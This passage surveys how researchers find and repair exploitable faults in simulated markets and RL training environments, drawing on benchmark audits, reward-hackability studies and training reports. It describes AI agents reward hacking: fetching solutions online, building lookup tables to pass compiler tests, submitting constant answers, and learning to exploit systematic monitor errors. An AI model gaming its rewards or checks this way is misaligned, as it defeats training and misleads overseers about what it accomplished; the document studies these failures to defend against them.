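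After training, Stephens and Exton recorded the prices at which the agents sold swords. They propose the method as a way for designers to test for exploits, but they describe price trends and report no exploit. Prices alone are an unreliable sign of an exploit because extra coins would tend to raise sword prices, duplicated swords would tend to lower them, and a market with both faults might look normal.

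The table shows which checks would find four of the constructed faults.

| Fault | Random ledger test | Search of the declared rules | Random trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding overpays for planks | Yes | No, unless it uses measured prices | Yes, if goods count as wealth |
| An agent can sell the same log twice | Yes, if a random sequence triggers it | No | Possibly |
| A hammer returns more than it cost to make | No, because the program follows the rules | Yes | Possibly |
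| Trees reappear when an agent leaves and returns | Only if the ledger counts trees | No | Unlikely |

### Agents that look for exploits

A learning agent can search for faults more purposefully than random actions can. Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues (2021), in *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried this at the game company Electronic Arts. They built small levels like those in shooting games and put known faults in some of them. In one level, a wall lacked the invisible shape that should have made it solid. A scripted agent followed prepared routes and never went through the wall. A reinforcement-learning agent, rewarded for approaching its goals and penalised equally for moving away, learned to take the shortcut through it.

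Another level had five areas where players would get stuck. The researchers found all five by marking where the learning agents ran out of time. The agents took about 30,000 actions a second, which Bergdahl and colleagues compare to 3,000 human players. Training needed between 50 million and a billion frames of play, depending on the level.

These levels involved movement but no goods or trade, so the result gives only general support for using learning agents to test economies. It shows that reward can lead an agent to a fault that a scripted test misses. It also suggests that the choice of reward for the testing agent matters, since an agent has little incentive to return to a fault that earns it nothing.

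In an economy, researchers could reward the tester directly for breaking the ledger. Its reward at each step would be the actual change in the total stock minus the declared change:

[S(t+1) − S(t)] − [P(t) − C(t)]

The tester would earn nothing for honest gathering and 0.8 for each plank sold separately at the faulty sawmill. It would therefore learn to buy and mill logs only because doing so leads to these sales. Researchers would then discard this agent, since the study needs agents trained on the study's own reward.

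Researchers can also prompt an existing language model to look for faults. *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (2026) describes coding agents that pursue goals written in plain language, log the bugs they encounter and turn successful runs into replayable tests. Researchers could similarly replay an exploit in a simulated economy after every change to check that the fault had not returned.

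### Audits of benchmarks and coding environments

The largest audits of this kind concern language-model tasks outside trading economies. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to audit benchmarks. The agent first maps how a benchmark calculates its scores and where it handles material that the model under test controls. It then looks for eight recurring types of flaw. Finally, it builds an exploit and runs it through the benchmark's official entry point to confirm that the flaw affects the score.

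BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks. On nine of the benchmarks, its exploits achieved nearly perfect scores without solving a single task. Most flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark, so the number of flaws is a poor measure of the harm they do. The same would be true of a simulated economy, where a single fault in the market code could matter more than many faults in rarely used recipes.

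Wang and colleagues then had a second coding agent repair the benchmarks. Almost all the original exploits stopped working, but BenchJack found new ones in the repaired versions. The repairs cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks. On those four, further rounds of repair and attack brought the share below 10%, and on two of them it reached zero within three rounds.

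Most of the failed repairs were to benchmarks with a weak design, such as one that runs the model under test and the scoring program in the same process. This finding applies to economies in which language models can write files or run code, because the ledger must be kept where the models cannot change it. It matters less for an agent that can only choose from a fixed list of moves and trades.

An audit's results also depend on which model looks for exploits. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined 49 tasks in which a model must fix a bug in real software and tests decide whether it succeeded. Rajan counted a task as hackable if its tests accepted a repair that behaved differently from the known correct one. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 11 tasks (22.4%) were hackable. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, an average of 57.8% were hackable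 over three runs, and 35 of the 49 were hackable in at least one run. A simulated economy that passes an audit may therefore fail if researchers repeat the audit with a stronger model.

An apparently successful attack can also be a false alarm. The first version of Rajan's audit, published in June 2026, gave a rate of 28.6%, but three of the 14 tasks it counted had accepted only correct repairs. Even a repair that behaves differently may be a valid alternative. If Rajan counted only differences on cases that the bug report describes, the rates would fall to 8.2% for the older model and 21.8% for the newer one. In an economy, a test agent that becomes rich may also have found a good, legitimate strategy, so researchers need to check the ledger to confirm that it exploited a fault.

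Fixes to an environment need checking too. Rajan had a language model write new tests to block the exploits, and 65 of the 105 tests with a clear result rejected the correct repair. A second model judged that the new tests had fixed seven of eight hackable tasks, but running the tests confirmed only one. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), which found exploits in 409 of 1,860 computer-terminal tasks, likewise stresses that a fix must leave legitimate solutions working. After fixing a market, researchers should replay both the exploit and ordinary purchases and sales, because a fix that blocks honest sales would also change how much agents accumulate.

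Researchers can check the audit itself by introducing errors on purpose. For 40 scientific tasks, Rajan corrupted correct answers in known ways and submitted them for scoring. The scoring programs for five tasks accepted clearly wrong answers, although none of Rajan's attacking models had exploited those five. Researchers could test an economic audit similarly by deleting the line that removes a sold log from the seller in a copy of the simulator, then checking whether the ledger test detects the error.

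The share of hackable tasks does not show how often models will exploit them. In DeepSWE, another set of coding tasks, Rajan's attacker found exploits for 9 of 112 tasks. But Rajan's strict review of 1,344 accepted solutions from five leading models confirmed only 12 (0.9%) as wrong. Language models did the reviewing, and Rajan treats both counts as lower bounds.

### Repeated screening at Xiaomi

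Xiaomi combined repeated attacks on its training environments with monitoring when it trained MiMo-V2.6. Before training, its engineers removed leaked solutions from the coding environments and restricted network access. They then had an agent search for remaining exploits, starting from examples from earlier experiments. The agent found many that Xiaomi had not observed during training. The engineers repaired the environments and reran the agent until it could no longer find an exploit in any of them.

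Xiaomi continued to review the model's runs during training for exploits the screening had missed. When a grading model confirmed that a run had relied on a leaked or external answer, the run earned no reward. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, the share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout. Each training step used about 25,000 runs, so 2% of a full batch would be 500 runs. The figure also excludes any exploits the reviewers did not recognise. Because Xiaomi used several safeguards together, the figure does not show how much the screening contributed.

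A simulated market has no direct equivalent of leaked solutions, but it also needs to be searched again after each repair, as the hide-and-seek agents showed. A test that finds no faults is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose only 1% of training runs discover a particular fault. A test with 100 runs would have a 37% chance of missing it, and an experiment with 80 runs would have a 55% chance that at least one agent found it. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that "the real test came during training" in another large training project with audited environments.

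## Monitoring training and repairing faults

Researchers also need to look for faults while agents train. *Avalon-M1* describes how the company General Reasoning did this while training a language model to work in teams. One copy of the model acts as chief executive and hires up to eight others, and training rewards them all for the shared result. Although the researchers had audited their environments beforehand, they merged 305 fixes into 114 environment repositories during the run.

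Most of the 147 environments are not economies. The largest group, 48, involves software, while 21 involve finance, and the published fault counts do not separate software from finance. Some environments ask the model to maximise its wealth, so earning a fortune there would not be evidence that the model is acquisitive. The audit is useful here mainly for its methods, which a study of a simulated market could adopt.

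### Four checks on the training records

The researchers examined the records of 10,000 to 100,000 sessions every one to three days. Each record contained the reason the session ended and everything the environment had returned to the agents, including rewards and errors.

The first checks were for violations of rules that should hold in every session, such as that a session produces only one final result and that every reward is a finite number. In an economy, these checks would include the ledger invariant and a rule that the market settles each order only once. Some of the faults in *Avalon-M1* have close economic equivalents. In 24 environments, agents working at the same time interfered with one another's files, counters or graders. A similar error in a market could let two agents buy the same log at the same moment.

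They also tracked how many sessions failed because of crashes and other technical problems. Researchers can rerun a lost session, but if a broken environment returns a score of zero, training treats the zero as a real outcome. *Avalon-M1* warns that these false zeros correlate with agents' actions and therefore bias learning. Suppose a market program crashes whenever an agent places more than 500 orders, and the agent then gets no reward. Agents would learn to place fewer orders and might end up with fewer coins, which researchers could mistake for restraint. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on a language model for command-line work, recommends excluding such environment failures from the training signal.

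A third check searched agents' commands and the environment's replies for signs of known exploits, such as attempts to read the grader's files. In a market, the signs might include orders for zero or negative quantities, long series of one-plank sales, or an agent selling more logs than it gathered or bought. This check takes little compute to run on every session, but it finds only exploits that someone has thought of.

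In the last check, the researchers looked for repeated scores. If many sessions end on exactly the same score, agents may have found an answer that earns credit whatever the question. In one environment, agents had to write a program that runs code in the WebAssembly format. A program that printed "error" for every input earned 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended on exactly that score. The researchers also rebuilt the agents' submissions from the three best sessions in each environment and checked what they did.

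Constant answers earned much of the score in 16 environments, and flawed reward design affected 11. In some of those 11, reward increased with the number of commands an agent issued. In others, a passive or losing player scored as well as an active or winning one. The categories overlap, so the counts cannot be added.

In the made-up market where a purse holds at most 1,000 coins, a cluster of agents with exactly 1,000 would be an obvious warning sign. Some other clusters would be harmless, since agents that stop gathering as soon as they can pay the 30-coin fee would also end with the same amount. Researchers could tell the two kinds apart by replaying a few runs and sorting each agent's coins by source.

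If long-horizon agents are richer than short-horizon agents, nearly all of the richest runs will come from the long-horizon group, and researchers who review only those runs may miss faults that only short-horizon agents use. Researchers should also review an equal number of randomly chosen runs from each group, ideally without knowing which group a run belongs to.

### Profits from remembered history

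Simulated financial markets often replay real events. In these simulations, any information dated after the agent's first decision is a leak. Researchers can remove files that contain it, but a language model may have been trained earlier on data about the events.

*Avalon-M1* describes an environment where agents bet on cricket matches and won 61.8% of their bets, whereas accurate market odds implied 57.5%. The researchers consider this consistent with hindsight, though skill at picking winners might also produce a gap. If every bet had fair odds for a 57.5% chance, each coin staked would return 0.618/0.575, or about 1.075 coins, on average. An agent that staked a tenth of its money each time would, on average, roughly double it in 100 bets.

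A ledger check would not detect an agent that profits by remembering past prices, because winning bets pay out under the rules. In a simulator of catastrophe insurance, researchers used a different safeguard, altering the historical storms slightly so that agents could not recognise a particular season. A study of acquisitiveness that trains language models on real prices would need to alter those prices in a similar way or use an invented price history. Even an agent trained from scratch could memorise prices if every episode replayed the same ones.

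### An upper limit on honest earnings

Researchers can also calculate the most an agent could earn without exploiting a bug and investigate any agent that earns more. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models speed up computer programs, flags suspicious code and any speedup that the hardware could not deliver. Together, these checks sent 54 of 10,633 graded submissions to manual inspection.

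In the sawmill economy, honest building earns at most 15 coins every 20 steps, or 0.75 coins a step, so an agent that starts with 100 coins can have at most 100 + 0.75 × 1,000 = 850 after 1,000 steps. Trading one log at a time through the faulty mill earns three coins every three steps, which brings the total to about 1,100 and sets off the alarm. An agent that reinvests its coins passes 850 after five trips.

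Checking the limit at every step gives an earlier warning. After three steps, the limit for an agent that isn't exploiting a bug is 102.25 coins, but one trip through the mill leaves an agent with 103.

However, an agent can use the fault and stay below the limit if it is otherwise inefficient. For example, an agent that spends half the episode on the loop and the other half building houses at half the best possible speed ends with about 790 coins, over 60% of them from the fault. Small amounts of exploitation can matter too, since the difference researchers want to measure between two groups may be only 6 coins.

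A limit on coins does not cover wealth held in other forms. An agent that spends its extra coins on stone, or takes wood from trees that regrow too soon, may hold very few coins. Researchers would need a separate limit for each good or a limit on the total value of an agent's property.

When agents trade, one can legitimately earn more than 850 coins by selling to others. If four agents trade only with one another and build houses, their combined limit is 3,400 coins. But checking the total against this limit can miss an exploit. One agent could exploit the mill and reach 1,100 coins while the others build at half speed and finish with 475 each, for a total of 2,525.

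An alarm is only a reason to inspect a run, because an agent can trigger it without exploiting a bug if the designers underestimated how much it could earn. For example, an agent that finds a way to build a house in 15 steps instead of 20 earns one coin a step and also ends with nearly 1,100 coins.

### Closing one route and opening another

A narrow repair to a confirmed fault may lead agents to another exploit. In one coding environment in *Avalon-M1*, agents could find solutions in the stored history of the software they were working on. After the researchers removed that history, an audit found that agents in 24 of 66 sessions had fetched the solution from the internet instead. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others, so training would have strongly reinforced this behavior.

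*Avalon-M1* summarises the lesson as "Close the property, not the symptom." In another case, agents had to write a compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run. One agent instead built a table of the correct outputs for the public test programs. The environment already used altered copies of these programs to catch such tables, but it changed only names and spacing. The table still matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best honest score was 289. More thorough alterations made 98.6% of the lookups fail. The complete remedy is to generate new test programs each time, because a table cannot contain answers to programs that did not exist when the agent made it.

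Liu and colleagues trained a model on written systems of rules and patched each loophole it exploited. When they extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five environments, scores peaked early in most of them, but the model kept finding new loopholes until the end. Many patches had restricted how a plan earned its score without removing the underlying mechanism, and later plans often used the same mechanism in wording that complied with the patch.

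The sawmill shows how this can happen with prices. The market should pay 1.2 coins per plank but rounds each order up to a whole coin, so agents sell planks one at a time. A tempting repair is a minimum order size. The table shows the best order an agent could still place and what the agent would earn from the four planks in a 5-coin log.

| Minimum order | Best order | Payment for the order | Average earned per log |
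|---|---|---|---|
| 1 plank | 1 plank | 2 coins | 8 coins |
| 2 planks | 2 planks | 3 coins | 6 coins |
| 4 planks | 6 planks | 8 coins | 5.33 coins |
| 7 planks | 7 planks | 9 coins | 5.14 coins |
| 12 planks | 12 planks | 15 coins | 5 coins |

The loop remains profitable until the minimum order reaches 12 planks. A minimum that high also prevents an honest builder from selling a few spare planks. Paying in tenths of a coin removes the fault for every order size without restricting honest sales. The simulator should enforce that no order pays more than the declared value of the goods.

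Safeguards often obstruct honest agents. In 23 environments, General Reasoning corrected cases where its own checks blocked honest work or where agents could not see their results. *Avalon-M1* recommends measuring a safeguard's effects in real sessions and making blocks reversible. In a study of acquisitiveness, a block on large or frequent trades could affect one group more than another. If long-horizon agents trade more, the block would reduce their honest savings and might hide a real difference between the groups.

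### Patching, cancelling reward and starting again

The quickest response is to patch the fault and continue training the same agents. This makes sense for a company that wants a capable model, and General Reasoning repaired environments this way throughout its run. But it is a problem in an experiment on acquisitiveness, because the agents keep whatever habits they learned from the fault.

The size of this effect would vary between runs. If researchers patch the market after 60 rounds, an agent that found the exploit in round 10 has practised it for 50 rounds, while one that found it in round 55 has practised it for five. Their final holdings may differ because of when they found the exploit.

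The method for choosing training environments can increase the damage from an exploit. General Reasoning's system trained more often in environments where reward was changing quickly, because rapid change suggested the model was learning. A newly found exploit also makes reward rise quickly. Agents trained in several markets with this method would probably get extra training in the faulty one, both when they found the exploit and when the patch made reward fall.

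Researchers can instead leave the fault in place and cancel the reward from runs that use it, but the effect depends on how they cancel it. Many methods for training language models run the same task several times and compare each reward with the group's average. Training then makes behaviour more likely if its reward is above the average and less likely if it is below. Suppose three runs earn 10, 12 and 14 points without using a fault, and a fourth earns 100 by using one.

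| Treatment of the exploiting run | Group average | Honest runs compared with average | Exploiting run compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep its reward | 34 | −24, −22, −20 | +66 |
| Set its reward to zero | 9 | +1, +3, +5 | −9 |
| Leave it out | 12 | −2, 0, +2 | No effect |

If a run that exploits a bug keeps its reward, training discourages even the best honest run. Setting the exploiting run's reward to zero, as Xiaomi did for MiMo-V2.6, teaches the agent to avoid the exploit, but it also makes the worst honest run look good by comparison. Leaving the run out, as *IQuest-Q1* does with confirmed cheating, preserves the comparison between honest runs but doesn't discourage the exploit.

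All of this depends on identifying the right runs. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a small language model on coding tasks that contained a loophole. An automated monitor checked for cheating, and the training program penalised whatever it flagged. In most runs, the model still learned to cheat and ended up worse at the real task than models trained without the loophole. Artificial monitors that made random mistakes worked at least as well as real monitors of similar accuracy. The real monitors made systematic mistakes, which the model could learn to exploit.

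Larger penalties may not solve the problem either. When Liu and colleagues made the penalties in their rule systems up to 20 times larger, the model took longer to find its first loophole but still rediscovered most of the known ones.

False alarms matter more when an exploit is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 episodes use a fault, and a monitor catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It flags 95 episodes that used the fault and 198 that did not. If every flagged episode has its reward cancelled, about two thirds of the cancellations are mistakes.

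In a study of accumulation, cancelling reward could change the trait that researchers want to measure. If they cancelled the reward of every agent with more than 850 coins, they would be training agents to stay below 850. Agents might then appear modest because wealth had reduced their reward. It would be better to use the ledger to identify the coins that came from the fault and remove exactly those from both the agent's reward and its balance, which amounts to patching the market.

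Returning to an earlier point in training removes some of what agents learned. *MACO-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three such returns while training a language model on office tasks. The grader was too lenient with invalid commands, and one run received full reward although the environment had rejected 90 of its commands. Performance collapsed at step 97, so the researchers added a penalty and resumed from a copy saved at step 70. After further failures at steps 146 and 187, they tightened the rules again and resumed from steps 130 and 170. Training then stayed stable until step 270.

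The three rollbacks discarded only 60 training steps in total. But the grader had been lenient from the start, so even the copy from step 70 had learned under the flawed rules. The researchers also kept earlier repairs when they added new ones, so it is unclear which change was enough to prevent another collapse.

In a simulated market, it is also hard to find a saved copy of the agent that the fault has not affected. Random play completes the sawmill loop now and then, so in most runs the agent will have profited from it within the first few thousand steps. Researchers could choose a copy saved before the fault became a large source of income, but the agent might already have learned something from it.

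Restarting every run in the repaired market takes the most compute and gives the clearest comparison. Researchers should include the runs that never used the exploit. In the two-horizon experiment, 1 of 20 short-horizon runs and 12 of 20 long-horizon runs found it. If researchers restarted only those 13, most short-horizon agents would have trained in the old market and most long-horizon agents in the new one, so the groups would differ in environment as well as horizon.

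### What to report

A paper on acquisitiveness should describe every fault its authors found, including how it worked, which resource it created and how they discovered it. It should also say what they searched for and how many alarms were false. Without this information, readers can't tell whether a report of no faults means that the market was sound or that nobody looked closely.

A patch's date is most useful when researchers link it to a training step and simulator version. Readers cannot tell from a calendar date alone which agents trained before the repair, especially if researchers ran several experiments at once. They should also save old versions of the simulator so that others can reproduce the exploit.

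For each training condition, the paper should give the number of affected runs and when agents first used the fault in each. It should also report the share of all episodes, and of rewarded episodes, in which agents used it. These two shares can differ greatly. In one of Zhang and colleagues' early training runs, the model used leaked solutions in 12.33% of its attempts at a set of coding tasks, but in 42.84% of the attempts that earned reward. The larger figure better indicates how much of the rewarded behaviour was cheating. *Avalon-M1* counts the environments that needed a repair, not the sessions in which agents exploited them.

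Finally, the paper should give its main results with the affected runs, without them, and with agents retrained after the repair. The table shows all three for the version of the two-horizon experiment in which the agents that save most find the exploit first.

| Runs included | Short horizon | Long horizon | Difference in coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| All original runs | 88 | 613 | 525 |
| Original runs that did not use the exploit | 40 | 32 | −8 |
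| All runs retrained in the repaired market | 40 | 46 | 6 |

A paper reporting only the first row would greatly exaggerate the effect of a long horizon on saving, and one reporting only the second would reverse its direction. If researchers lack the resources to retrain their agents, they should publish both rows and say that the experiment leaves the effect unresolved.
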